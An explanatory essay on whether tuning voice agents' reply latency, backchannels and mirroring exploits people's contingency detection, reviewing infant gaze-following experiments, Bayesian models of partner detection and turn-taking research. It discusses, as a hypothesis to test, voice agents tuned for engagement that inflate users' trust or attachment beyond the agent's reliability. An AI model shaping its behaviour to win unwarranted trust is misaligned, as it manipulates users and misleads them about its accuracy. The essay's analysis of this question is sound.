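# Whether tuning voice agents' timing and responsiveness exploits innate human social detectors

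## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A voice agent is an AI system that converses in speech, whether as an assistant, a companion or a telephone service. Engineers work on what the agent says, but also on how soon it answers, whether it makes small sounds of listening while the user talks, and sometimes how closely its manner of speaking follows the user's. The worry is that such tuning exploits people's readiness to treat whatever responds at the right moment as a social partner, so that they trust the agent, or grow attached to it, more than they have reason to.

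Suppose a user tells a voice agent that her manager picked apart her report in front of the whole team while she just sat there. The agent answers that this sounds humiliating and asks what the manager objected to. In one version, the agent murmurs "mhmm" as she finishes the part about the manager, and starts answering 0.8 seconds after her last word. In the other, it stays silent while she talks and starts the same answer, in the same voice, after 3 seconds. Most people would probably guess that the first version feels more like talking to somebody who listens. The dispute is about what follows from that feeling and whether it is wrong to produce it.

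A turn is one speaker's contribution, from when she starts talking until she yields. The gap is the time from the end of one turn to the start of the next. If the user stops at second 12.0 and the agent starts at second 12.8, the gap is 0.8 seconds; if the agent starts at 11.8, they overlap and the gap is minus 0.2 seconds. Response latency is the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the agent's reply.

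Published latency figures may not be comparable, because they can measure different intervals. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing the time to first audio with the time from the end of the user's speech to the reply, or with the time from microphone to action. Detecting the end of the user's speech also takes time. Older systems waited for about 300 milliseconds of silence before treating a turn as over, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a test for spoken dialogue models, scores both how short the latency is and how far it is from a human's at the same point in the conversation. The second score may well matter more for a claim about social response, because a shorter latency is not necessarily more human.

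The "mhmm" is a backchannel, a brief sign of listening given while the other person holds the turn. To produce one at the right moment, an agent should be full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. An "mhmm" also implies "I follow you", which can be false. *DuplexAct* (2026), another test of full-duplex models, adds the demanding condition that what the agent says later must fit the understanding its backchannel expressed.

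A designer could also add mirroring, which means matching a partner's pitch, pace, loudness, wording or movement. The agent would slow down and lower its pitch as the tired user does. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) counts matching the user's style among the cues that can make an agent feel like a socially present partner.

All of this rests on contingency, the dependence of one party's behaviour on what the other has just done. The slow version of the exchange has some contingency, since its answer is about her manager and her report, but it has none while she is talking. The example is only an illustration, because it changes both the latency and the backchannel. If users preferred the first version, nobody could tell which change they were responding to.

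### A chain of four links

The claim that timing exploits a social detector breaks down into four smaller claims:

1. People have a detector for responsive partners.
2. A voice agent's timing triggers it.
3. Triggering it raises trust or attachment beyond what the agent's reliability warrants.
4. Tuning the agent for users' preference, or for how much they use it, strengthens the effect.

Developmental psychologists call the proposed detector contingency detection, meaning the ability to recognise from the timing and pattern of events that something is responding to oneself. Beier and Carey (2013) trace the idea to John Watson, who suggested that infants from about four months prefer contingency that is high but imperfect, and that this preference steers them towards social objects. Other people respond less reliably than an infant's own limbs but, unlike the weather, they do respond. Gergely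 Csibra and György Gergely later proposed that infants infer a communicative partner when high but imperfect contingency has the structure of turn-taking.

Infant experiments are the natural way to test for such a detector. They would confirm it if infants who had not had much chance to learn conversation treated a novel object with well-timed responses as a partner, but did not treat an equally predictable non-social event the same way. If infants reacted alike to anything they could control, a general sense of cause and effect would explain the result without a detector for partners. The idea would also be in doubt if the response appeared only after long practice with that particular kind of exchange.

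Even if the detector exists, voice agents might not trigger it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes psychological theories in which people see human qualities in machines largely involuntarily, but only when some cue signals enough likeness to a human. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that responsiveness should be enough on its own to evoke a social response, and they list response timing and message contingency among the cues that convey it. But they also hold that a human-sounding voice is enough on its own, and voice agents already have one. People may be polite to a voice agent or feel that someone is there because of its voice, so these reactions prove little about the effect of timing. The test has to keep the voice and the words fixed and change only the timing.

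A yoked control can test whether contingency matters. It is a comparison condition that receives the same events as the test condition, but timed to someone else's behaviour. One group of users would hear "mhmm" at moments that fit their own speech, and the other would hear it just as often, but at moments that fit a stranger's. If the first group treated the agent more like a partner, contingency would explain at least part of the difference. If the groups did not differ, the voice or the number of friendly noises would be the likelier explanation for how users treated the agent.

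### When is trust too high?

Trust inflation is a rise in trust caused by how an agent behaves socially, with no matching rise in its reliability. The third link also requires trust to end up higher than that reliability warrants. Suppose an agent gives correct answers 80% of the time. Users of the slow version guess that it is right 60% of the time, and users of the quick version guess 75%. Timing has inflated trust but also made it more accurate. If users of the quick version had guessed 90%, timing would have raised their trust above what the agent's accuracy warrants. A study that finds only that people trust the quicker agent more therefore doesn't confirm the link. The study must also compare trust with the agent's actual accuracy, and preferably measure behavior, such as whether people accept more wrong answers from the quick version than from the slow one.

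There is some reason to expect a problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026), on manipulative design in AI conversations, describes trust in chatbots as often poorly matched to their accuracy and shaped instead by humanlike framing, apparent authority and fluent language. Timing is not on that list, and the third link is in effect the claim that it should be. A voice agent can also start speaking quickly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answer. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes a system in which one model keeps the conversation moving while another does the harder reasoning. A listener who takes a quick start as a sign that the agent knows the answer would be judging by the first model, when the harder reasoning comes from the second.

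Misplaced trust matters more when the agent can act. Xu and colleagues define voice agents to include systems that produce consequences as well as speech, and they observe that timing and backchannels can affect what users are willing to say or authorise. Misplaced trust could then lead users to disclose information or approve a payment, as well as to believe something false.

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which a person seeks the partner for comfort and is distressed by its loss. It is harder to assess because no accuracy score shows how much attachment an agent deserves. A test would instead have to examine the person's life, for instance by measuring emotional reliance, meaning dependence on an AI system for emotional support to a degree that harms the user's life or relationships. It would also have to run for weeks or months. Xu and colleagues caution that ratings of appropriateness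 from short sessions do not predict long-term relational outcomes.

The claim also depends on which kind of responsiveness is meant. Julian De Freitas, whose work on AI companions Harvard summarises, calls them "hyper attachment objects", partly because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. A companion could offer all of that by text with a five-second delay, so evidence that people bond with such products is not yet evidence about timing within a conversation. For timing to affect attachment, otherwise identical agents with different timing would have to produce different degrees of it. If they did not, the link would fail for attachment, though it might still hold for trust.

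### What tuning could add

Developers can adjust the timing of a voice agent's responses. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that predicts when a backchannel (a short listener response such as "mm-hm") should begin and makes the model produce one once the probability crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the agent backchannel more often. The component does not check whether the model has understood anything.

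Now suppose a company tries two thresholds, keeps the one users prefer, and repeats the process. It might instead choose by an engagement metric, such as minutes of use per day or return rate. If well-timed murmurs make people feel heard, and feeling heard makes them rate the agent highly or come back the next day, the process will gradually favour more effective murmurs, even if nobody involved has heard of contingency detection. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass anticipated this for media in general in *The Media Equation* (1996), where they wrote that designers were gradually discovering, by trial and error, how media work on people.

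That story is plausible, but plausible stories about optimisation are easy to invent. To confirm it, someone would have to tune one copy of an agent for preference or use and another for getting tasks right, and find more unwarranted trust or attachment with the first. The result could easily go the other way. Users might find frequent backchannels irritating, in which case tuning for preference would remove them. Or the timing people like best might also cause the fewest misunderstandings. The other three links could still hold in either case, but the effect would then be a byproduct of machines that talk, and commercial tuning would not make it worse.

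### Innate mechanism or learned habit

The strong version of the claim holds that people are born with a mechanism dedicated to finding responsive partners. Its best-known precursor is Reeves and Nass's evolutionary argument that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so an automatic social response was safe, and that modern media now "engage old brains". Their argument covers puppets and television as well as computers, while the strong version is limited to a mechanism that responds to contingency.

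On the weak version of the claim, people respond this way because they have had a lot of practice at conversation. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) explains how this would work. ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors", the research programme that grew up around Nass.) People build up scripts, such as one for ordering a beer, from many similar encounters. When a machine shows enough social cues, they follow the script without thinking about whether it fits. The paper adds that people may by now have developed separate scripts for machines, and may apply those just as thoughtlessly.

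An automatic response is not necessarily innate, since literate adults read automatically but had to learn how. Asking users what they believe does not show whether the response is innate either. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) distinguishes applying social rules mindlessly from anthropomorphism in the sense of a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. For example, the user with the bad day can know that she is talking to software and still respond to the "mhmm".

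Only the first link needs the strong version, and only if the detector is supposed to be innate. A machine can also trigger a learned habit, which can lead to too much trust and be strengthened by tuning, so evidence against an innate detector would not clear the designers of exploitation. Whether the response is learned or innate does affect how it is likely to change. A learned habit should differ with upbringing and experience, and it might weaken as people get used to voice agents and form a separate script for them (though they have little occasion to if an agent's timing closely matches a person's). An innate mechanism should already be present in small children and be harder to unlearn. Even so, Reeves and Nass accept that people can think their way out of the response, though the effort is hard to keep up when they are tired or busy.

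### The case for good timing

The rival view is that good timing is mostly good engineering. Uberti and Malkani describe a problem their team faced: an agent cuts the user off if it guesses too early that she has finished, and feels sluggish if it guesses too late. After three seconds of silence, the user also cannot tell whether the agent is working, has misheard her or has lost the connection, so she may start again just as the reply arrives. A backchannel removes this doubt, and OpenAI gives that reason for including them in its current voice models. According to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the agent says "mhmm" or "got it" so that "you know it's following along".

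Suppose the user then asks the agent to email her manager, but changes her mind while it is answering. An agent that can listen while it speaks may catch this. If it can also tell an "mm" of agreement from a real interruption, it will not fall silent every time she makes a noise. This responsiveness gives her more control, although Xu and colleagues point out that a system may stop speaking without cancelling the action. If users trust such an agent more because they can correct it, and fewer mistakes survive as a result, the extra trust is deserved.

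Both views could be right about the same "mhmm", but they predict different results when timing has no practical use. An experiment could give people a single spoken answer of known accuracy, with nothing to interrupt or repair, and vary only the delay. Trust should hardly change under the rival view but rise with better timing under the exploitation claim. A second experiment could replace the "mhmm" with a small light that comes on whenever the agent has registered the user's words, which would give much of the same practical information with far less of the social cue. If people trusted the agent just as much with the light, there would be little left for a social detector to explain.

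## Do people have a built-in detector of responsive partners?

The idea of such a detector began with an experiment that the psychologist John Watson published in 1972. He laid two-month-olds on a pressure-sensing pillow that turned a mobile above the crib whenever they moved their heads. *Infomax Control as a Model of Real Time Behavior* (Movellan, 2005) reports that the infants had four daily sessions of ten minutes. After about 200 responses on average, they were moving their heads more often than infants who had no control over their mobile. At about the same time, they began to smile and coo at the mobile, as infants do at their caregivers.

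Watson needed the second group because a moving mobile might make any infant smile. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) describes this group as a yoked control. These infants also saw a mobile move, but not in response to them. They did not smile and coo in the same way, so the first group must have been reacting to the link between their own movements and the mobile's.

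That still doesn't mean they took the mobile for a partner. Making something happen may be fun in itself, and infants smile when they are having fun. *Choice Responding in Infants and Preschoolers* (1987), a thesis on whether children prefer to be in control, pointed out that the evidence for this pleasure also consisted largely of observations and anecdotes about smiling and cooing, so the same behavior was being used to support both theories. A case reported in *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* has the same problem. An eight-month-old girl with the development of a six-week-old learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow, and began to smile for the first time, both at the mobile and at her mother. Controlling the toy may have prompted a social response, or she may simply have been more alert. With one child and no yoked control, nobody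 can tell which.

### Following a thing without a face

Later experiments looked for a reaction that pleasure alone was less likely to explain. Most used gaze following, which is infants' tendency to look where another person turns to look. If an infant also follows the turn of a faceless object, but only after the object has responded to her, she may be treating it as something that can see or point.

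Watson and Javier Movellan tried this in 1986 with a robot head, a box with abstract patterns on its sides. *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem* (Movellan and Watson, 2002) reports the results for 28 infants aged about ten months. For half of them, the robot flashed, made sounds or turned when they vocalised or moved suddenly. Each of the others got a replay of what the robot had done for an infant in the first group. Infants with the responsive robot vocalised or moved suddenly about ten times a minute, the others about twice. When the robot later turned to one side, the first group looked that way on 32% of trials and the second on 18%. This comparison used a one-tailed test and left out one outlying pair. The responsive robot had also turned towards noises during the first few minutes, so infants could have learned that there was something to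 see where it turned.

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, removed that last possibility and tested 83 twelve-month-olds. Most of them faced a furry brown object about the size of a dog, with or without a face. In the responsive conditions, it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when she moved. It responded to 90% of these infants' actions within a second. In the yoked conditions, its activity followed 14% of the infants' actions within a second, by coincidence. After a minute of this, the object turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers counted looks in the direction of the turn and subtracted looks the other way, so infants looking at random would score zero on average.

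| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive adult stranger | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

Every score except the last differed from chance in the expected direction. Responsiveness alone was enough, as the theory requires, but so was a face alone, and the two together did no better than either one. If a human-sounding voice affects adults as the face affected these infants, improving a voice agent's timing might add very little.

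The experiment also had a confound that its yoked control did not remove. Before each infant spent a minute with the object, an assistant greeted the object. In the responsive conditions, it turned to the assistant and beeped and flashed back; in the others, it did nothing. Infants in the responsive conditions had therefore seen the object respond to someone else before it responded to them.

In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-months-old Infants*, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues (2011) used a computer to respond to infants, with no such demonstration. They showed 18 infants an abstract shape on a screen with an eye tracker. Once an infant had looked at the shape for 150 milliseconds, the program waited up to another 150 milliseconds, then made the shape move and play a sound. Another 18 infants saw recordings of the same animations. When the shape later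 turned towards one of two others, the first group followed the turn and the second did not. In the first group, 15 infants directed more of their first looks to the indicated side and one directed more to the other side. Among infants who saw the recordings, the numbers were ten and seven. The groups differed clearly in how often and how long they looked at the indicated shape, but the difference in their average first-look scores was only marginal (p = 0.073).

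Even here the groups' experiences differed slightly. The live shape moved only when the infant was already looking, so the first group watched it for 76% of the time it was moving, against 59% for the second. A yoked control equalises what is on the screen, but infants can still differ in how much of it they see. Both groups watched the turn itself equally, which makes a simple difference in attention a less likely explanation. This is probably the best evidence that an infant's own experience of being responded to can change how she treats an object, even without a face, voice or friendly adult.

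### When good timing is not enough

In those experiments the object responded to the infant. Beier and Carey tested 175 infants, aged twelve to thirteen months, who only watched an object respond to someone else. The object had no face and beeped in alternation with an experimenter, who talked to it, clapped his hands at it playfully, or knocked two sticks together with a blank expression. The beeps depended equally on his actions in all three conditions. When the object later turned, infants who had seen the conversation looked in the same direction. Infants who had seen the hand clapping also did so, but by only one of three ways of scoring their looks. Those who had seen the sticks did not, even when the experimenter had stared at the object throughout.

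So good timing isn't enough for an observer, who also seems to need the exchange to look social. Beier and Carey conclude that watching an exchange and taking part in one probably engage different mechanisms. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict the results with objects that responded to infants directly, and a person talking to a voice agent is also taking part. But none of these experiments tested whether infants would also follow an object that responded to them in an obviously mechanical way. Beier and Carey note that pianos and mirrors respond to us without being social partners. Comparing a responsive object with an unresponsive one can't show how infants distinguish a partner from things like these.

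Tauzin and Gergely varied the sounds exchanged and kept the timing fixed. Ten-month-olds watched two drop-shaped figures on a screen take turns making three sounds, with a 1.5-second pause between turns. In one version, each figure repeated the other's sounds exactly. In another, it answered with completely new sounds, and in a third, about half the sounds carried over. When one figure then turned towards an object, only infants who had seen the third version looked more at that object than at the other one. Each version had 48 infants, but the researchers tested only the group that heard completely new sounds for this paper and took the other two groups from their earlier work.

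This suggests that infants want a reply to depend on what came before without copying it. That would be a bad sign for a voice agent that only repeated its user's words, or murmured at well-chosen moments regardless of what she was saying. The analogy is loose, though, because matching someone's pace differs from repeating every sound, and the infants were watching two shapes, not being spoken to. The two shapes also passed the test without any social gestures, which seems to conflict with the stick-clapping result from another laboratory, where an object failed even though it took turns with a person. The link between the shapes' sounds may have made up for the missing social cues, but none of these experiments tests that.

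A more basic doubt is whether gaze following shows that an infant has detected a partner. Csibra and Gergely's theory is that infants follow a turn because they take a signal such as eye contact to mean that someone is communicating with them. *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014) replicated the finding that infants follow an actor's gaze after eye contact but not without any cue. But infants followed it just as well after the actor shivered, which catches the eye but isn't addressed to anyone. *Gaze following* (2022), a review, describes conflicting results on whether six-month-olds need a communicative signal, and evidence that arousal makes them follow more. A toy that reacts to everything an infant does is presumably exciting, so some of what looks like detecting a partner could be an excited infant paying attention.

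### Watson's module

In his *Oral History Interview* (2004) for the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD), Watson proposed a specific mechanism for how infants detect that something responds to them. The infant keeps a record of her actions and of events within a certain time of them, and works out two probabilities: how often the event follows her action, and how often her action precedes the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she kicks ten times and a mobile moves after eight of the kicks. The first probability is 80%. If the mobile moves twenty times in all, and only eight of those movements follow a kick, the second is 40%. Together, the two probabilities indicate that her kicks move the mobile but that something else moves it too.

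When an infant moves her arm, she sees it move every time and at once. Such perfect contingency would suggest that she is seeing her own body. Watson, who developed these ideas with György Gergely, thought that infants first seek out perfect contingency, which teaches them how their bodies work. In his account, a "contingency module" switches the infant's preference at around three months to high but imperfect contingency, which turns her attention towards other people.

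Some findings fit this theory. Movellan and Watson cite work by Ann Bigelow in which infants of four to five months responded most to strangers who were about as responsive as the infants' own mothers. They responded less to strangers who were either less or more responsive than that. If adults have a similar preference, a designer could make an agent too responsive.

Other results fit less well. Watson's own two-month-olds cooed at the mobile about a month before the module was supposed to turn them towards the social world. In the eye-tracking experiment, eight-month-olds followed the shape even though its responses were close to perfectly contingent. It responded to almost every sustained look, with at most 150 milliseconds of random delay. Infants may prefer a broad range of responsiveness rather than a particular degree of imperfection.

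Watson told SRCD that there was not much empirical support for the two-way calculation. He had also tried to use the theory to help a child with Rett syndrome, a disorder in which girls lose skills they had acquired. He thought her module had reverted to seeking perfect contingency. He worked with her for over a year and judged that the attempt had failed. He had originally hypothesised that newborns do not know what people look like and find them by their responsiveness. By 2004 there was a fair amount of evidence that infants can recognise human forms and sounds directly, and he accepted that, if this evidence held up, his hypothesis was to some degree wrong. He fell back on the view that a face or voice attracts the infant weakly at first, and that appropriate responses then confirm it. The scores for the furry object are hard to reconcile even with this version, since a face needed no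 confirmation at twelve months.

### Detection as inference

Movellan instead asked what an ideal detector would do. *Detecting contingencies* (Butko and Movellan, 2010) introduces the problem with a phone call. Peter says hello, and somebody answers in Basque. He repeats himself and hears more Basque. He understands nothing, but he has the distinct impression that a person, not a recording, is trying to talk to him. He can judge this almost only from the timing and the back-and-forth, and an infant is in roughly the same situation.

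A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such evidence adds up. Suppose a sound follows each of your utterances within one second with probability 0.8 if a partner is there, and with probability 0.2, from something else in the room, if nobody is. A sound in that second is then four times as likely with a partner as without (0.8 / 0.2), so three answered utterances in a row favour a partner by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the next utterance gets no answer, the evidence drops to 16 to 1, because silence is four times as likely without a partner (probability 0.8) as with one (0.2).

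How convinced you should be that you have a partner also depends on how likely you thought it was beforehand. If you put the chance at 1%, three answers raise it to 39% and a fourth raises it to 72%.

If the window is narrower, so that a chance sound falls into it only 5% of the time, and the partner still hits it 80% of the time, each answer counts 16 to 1 (0.8 / 0.05). Two answers then count 256 to 1, more than three answers in the wider window. Tight timing is stronger evidence because fewer chance sounds fall into the window, but only if the partner still hits it often enough. If the partner hit the narrow window only 20% of the time, each answer would count 4 to 1, as before.

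This calculation depends on whether replies arrive when the listener expects them, not on how fast they arrive. A partner who always took exactly three seconds would be just as easy to detect if the listener expected that delay. To find out what delay to expect from people, Movellan had four of them, aged 4 to 35, answer a machine's sounds over 150 trials. Their replies peaked at about 1.3 seconds, and he set the model's window at 0.8 to 2.4 seconds. A voice agent's reply would fall just inside such a window if it began at 0.8 seconds, but the model would treat a reply that began at 3 seconds as background noise.

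The example took the two probabilities as given, but the full model has to estimate them by comparing how often it detects sound inside the window with how often it detects sound at other times. It also has to choose when to make a sound, since calling out tests whether anyone replies and staying quiet measures the background noise. Butko and Movellan calculated the policy that gains the most information over time, and it resembles turn-taking even though they didn't program any turns. Under this policy, the model waits until the window has closed, then calls again once the uncertainty about replies is about nine times the uncertainty about the background.

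They compared the model with a video of one ten-month-old from the 1986 experiment, whom they call Baby-9. He vocalised seven times in 43 seconds, starting a new sound every 5.8 seconds on average. The model, which also got an answer every time, made six sounds, one every 5.9 seconds on average. It began with a 1% probability that it had a partner, and this rose above 50% at the fourth response, about when people watching the video feel that the baby has caught on.

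This match is striking, but it involves only one baby. Movellan says that most of the infants in the experiment seemed apprehensive at first and did not behave this way. The model is better evidence that a responsive partner can be detected from timing than that infants generally detect one this way.

Movellan also ran the detector on a small humanoid robot with a microphone and a loudspeaker. Its only input was whether the sound around it was above or below a threshold. In ordinary offices the robot detected within a few calls whether somebody was answering, and within seconds when a person turned away to talk to someone else. At one very noisy conference, people had to speak loudly and stand close. These are Movellan's impressions from demonstrations, and he gives no error rates. Still, it seems clear that very little information is enough, at least in a room where only people answer. The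 robot also illustrates the exploitation worry in its simplest form, because a loudspeaker programmed to reply inside the window would have passed for a person, and the robot had no other way to tell them apart.

Someone talking to a modern voice agent, however, has more evidence than timing. If she complains about her manager and the agent asks what the manager objected to, that reply is very unlikely to be a coincidence, whether it took one second or ten. An ideal detector that understood language would not need timing as well. A faster reply would make a difference only if the human detector reacts to timing even when the words are sufficient evidence, or if it works when there are no words to judge, such as while the user is still talking. The second possibility gives backchannels a role that response latency might not have.

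### Is any of this innate?

The infants who followed faceless objects were eight to twelve months old and had spent their whole lives with people who answered them. Butko and Movellan estimate, deliberately roughly, that an infant makes about 60,000 vocalisations in the first ten months, each a chance to learn what happens next. Experiments at this age can therefore show that infants have a detector, but not that they were born with it.

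Evidence from the youngest infants matters most for deciding whether such a detector is innate. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, describe considerable evidence that infants of two and three months notice when their kicks, sucking or sounds control a light, a tone or a mobile, and some evidence that they do so from birth. That makes a general ability to notice contingency a good candidate for being innate. But an infant could notice that it controls a light without being able to detect a partner. The only sign that infants this young detect a partner is the smiling and cooing, which has been ambiguous since 1972.

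Gaze following isn't good evidence for a built-in detector either. According to *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021), nobody has found it in newborns. Newborns are quicker to spot a target on the side that a pair of eyes has just moved toward, but they could be tracking the movement, which ends closer to that target. The paper argues that infants could learn gaze following without understanding other people's intentions, and *Learning Process of Gaze Following* (2020) models how they might learn it through reinforcement. An infant who happens to look where her mother is looking often finds something interesting there, so she follows her mother's gaze again.

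Johnson and colleagues objected that such accounts don't explain why a habit learned from people's turning heads would carry over to a furry lump. Shape and movement can't be the reason, because the unresponsive lump had those too, and a face can't be, because some of the lumps had none. They concluded that the infants must have grouped the responsive lump with people on the basis of something abstract, which they think was the idea of a being with intentions. Movellan and Watson thought this interpretation gave too small a role to learning. They proposed that infants group things by how they respond, so one group might contain some people, some animals and some toys, but not other people. When a new object responds like the members of a group, the infant tries whatever works with them. This explains the same results without an inborn concept of a partner.

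Butko and Movellan also checked whether an infant would have time to learn. They simulated a learner whose only reward was becoming less uncertain about whether someone was responding. After 60,000 vocalisations it gathered information more than 99.5% as well as the best possible policy. This could explain how the slow learners of Watson's experiment turn into ten-month-olds who need less than a minute. But the programmers had built in the existence of responsive partners, roughly how soon they reply, and the ability to draw perfect inferences from what the learner heard. It had to learn only when to call out. The simulation therefore shows that part of the skill can be learned, but not where the rest comes from.

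Comparing cultures could help show whether the detector is innate or learned. Tauzin and Gergely say that sensitivity to turn-taking appears to be universal. An innate detector would explain that, but learning would explain it equally well if infants everywhere grow up among people who take turns. A better test would compare infants whose communities respond to them at very different rates or delays. If each group preferred its own community's timing, as the infants in Bigelow's work preferred their mothers' level of responsiveness, then at least the detector's setting would be learned. The experiments on faceless objects come from laboratories in the United States, London and Hungary, and none makes this comparison.

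The most likely account on this evidence is that infants have an early and perhaps inborn readiness to notice contingency of all kinds, and learn from the people around them how partners behave. An innate mechanism dedicated to partners remains possible, but the results of the experiments described here can be explained without one.

### Adults who know better

Infants are useful to study here because they have no beliefs about software. If an eight-month-old follows a shape on a screen because it responded to her, her reaction doesn't depend on language, knowledge of what a conversation is for, or a wish to please the experimenter. A similar reaction could well persist in adults alongside what they know about software.

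Whether the reaction does survive and what it would lead to are separate questions. An infant who looks where an object points hasn't trusted it with anything, or formed a bond with it after a few minutes. She also has no firm belief that nobody is there, so her behavior can't show how such a belief would affect the reaction.

Beier and Carey showed 89 adults a bright green object that was plainly a contraption, and asked them afterwards in writing why it had turned. When it had beeped in turn with a friendly experimenter, 11 of 19 adults described it in mental terms, for instance as wanting to talk to the lights. When the experimenter chatted to it and it stayed silent, 6 of 20 did. When it took turns with the knocking of sticks, 2 of 17 did, and theKresult was the same with a column of flashing lights. The adults distinguished these cases much as the infants had, though they can't have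 thought the object was alive.

The infant mechanism may still have been active in these adults and made mental words come to mind more easily. Or the adults may have been playing along with a man who was pretending to have a conversation. Beier and Carey find this second explanation less natural, because he pretended just as hard when the object was silent, and fewer people joined in. But it is easier to join in a game when the other player responds, so the silent condition does not rule out playing along. These adults were also onlookers, and what they wrote was a figure of speech as much as a belief. The same is true of a user who says that her voice agent "was listening". Beier and Carey suggest measuring something people do without reflecting, such as whether their attention shifts automatically in the direction the object turns. An adult who was only playing along would have little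 reason to respond that way.

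## What does the speed of a reply tell people in human conversation?

The people who answered Movellan's machine took about 1.3 seconds to respond to its sounds, but people respond to one another far faster. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) gives the most common gap between turns as about 200 milliseconds, not much longer than a syllable. A voice agent that starts its answer after 0.8 seconds is slow by that standard.

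The typical gap is puzzlingly short because nobody can put an utterance together that fast. A person shown a picture of a dog takes about 600 milliseconds to start saying "dog". Settling on what to name takes roughly 175 milliseconds, finding the word takes 75, and assembling its sounds and preparing to articulate them takes 350. Preparing a simple sentence takes about 1,500 milliseconds. If listeners started planning only when the speaker stopped, the typical gap would be at least three times as long as it is.

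Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners plan their replies while the speaker is still talking. A listener works out as early as she can what the speaker is doing, such as asking a question or making an offer, and begins to prepare a reply. She holds it back until she hears signs that his turn is ending, such as a drawn-out last syllable. The average turn lasts about 1.7 seconds, so she may have to start preparing around the middle of it.

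*Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) describes a quiz experiment that supports this account. One version of a question was "Which character, also called 007, appeared in the famous movies?", and the other put "007" at the end. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, and recordings of their brain activity suggested that they were already preparing the answer during the question. Even with the early clue, they took 650 milliseconds on average, probably because they hadn't finished preparing. In another experiment, people took just over 200 milliseconds to answer questions with very predictable endings, such as "Are dogs your favourite animal?"

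Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund objected that over 40% of gaps last longer than 200 milliseconds, so people who reply after those gaps could be reacting to silence. But a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, since a consonant such as "t" can contain one nearly that long. Choosing between even two prepared responses takes another 350 milliseconds. A reaction to silence would therefore take about 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82% of replies begin within 500, so it may explain some slow replies but can't explain most replies.

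### How universal is the timing?

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided talking at once and kept silences short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the average delay before answering a yes/no question in that study was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. These figures are somewhat low for speech because the researchers counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer. Some other studies of English found average gaps of over 400 milliseconds.

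The range may also be wider than the one found in ten languages. *Expanded transition spaces* gives an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer for Garrwa, an Australian language, but from only 62 cases. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. Even sign languages have a typical gap of about 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so the pattern doesn't depend on sound.

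Stivers and colleagues think this shared pattern probably has evolved foundations. Levinson and Torreira add that infants already alternate sounds with their caregivers at three months, with gaps of about 1.5 seconds. The gaps shrink to around 800 milliseconds before the child can talk, lengthen as the child struggles with language, and reach adult values only late in middle childhood. So turn-taking may well be instinctive, but children need years of practice to do it at adult speed. Adults also adjust their gaps to those of each new partner, so people must partly learn what sounds late. A voice agent that always answered after half a second would be close to average for a Dane but noticeably slow for a Japanese speaker, at least after a yes/no question.

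Because people expect a prompt answer, they read meaning into a late one. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and disagreements, and in experiments a gap of 600 milliseconds is enough to make listeners suspect a refusal or disagreement. Corps (2023), in *Why is responding quickly important in conversation?*, gives the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in his office on Monday and, after 1.86 seconds of silence, answers himself, "Probably not." People also judge slow answers to be less sincere, according to *Slow Lies*. Anyone who knows how conversation usually goes could make these inferences without a special detector.

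### Do people feel closer to fast repliers?

In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested whether speed also affects how close people feel. In Study 1, they split 66 students into six groups of eleven and had the members of each group talk in pairs for ten minutes at a time. Most of the 322 conversations were between people who had never met. After each one, the students rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched a video of it while moving a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

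People felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps and enjoyed them more. Students who usually answered quickly also left their partners feeling more connected. This relationship was strong, with partners feeling 0.63 standard deviations less connected when a student was one standard deviation (a measure of how much the students varied) slower than average. Speed was a much weaker guide to when people felt connected within a conversation. Across 30-second pieces of each conversation, the corresponding figure was 0.03.

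The researchers also attributed each gap to the person who ended it, and found that students felt more connected when their partner replied quickly. The students' own speed had a weaker relationship with connection, which could have been due to chance. One would expect this if people take a quick reply as a sign that the other person is listening.

In Study 2, 22 of the students returned to talk to three close friends each, producing 65 usable conversations. The friends rated nearly all the conversations so highly that the researchers couldn't compare one with another. Within conversations, however, people again felt more connected at moments when replies came faster, and their friend's speed again mattered more than their own.

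Neither study manipulated timing, so neither can show that quick replies make people feel connected. The researchers suspect that connection also speeds up replies, because people who understand each other can more easily predict what comes next. People who reply quickly may also be better company in other ways. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people replied faster if observers rated them as better listeners or if they did more to validate what their partner said. Their partners might have responded to the good listening, with speed as a byproduct.

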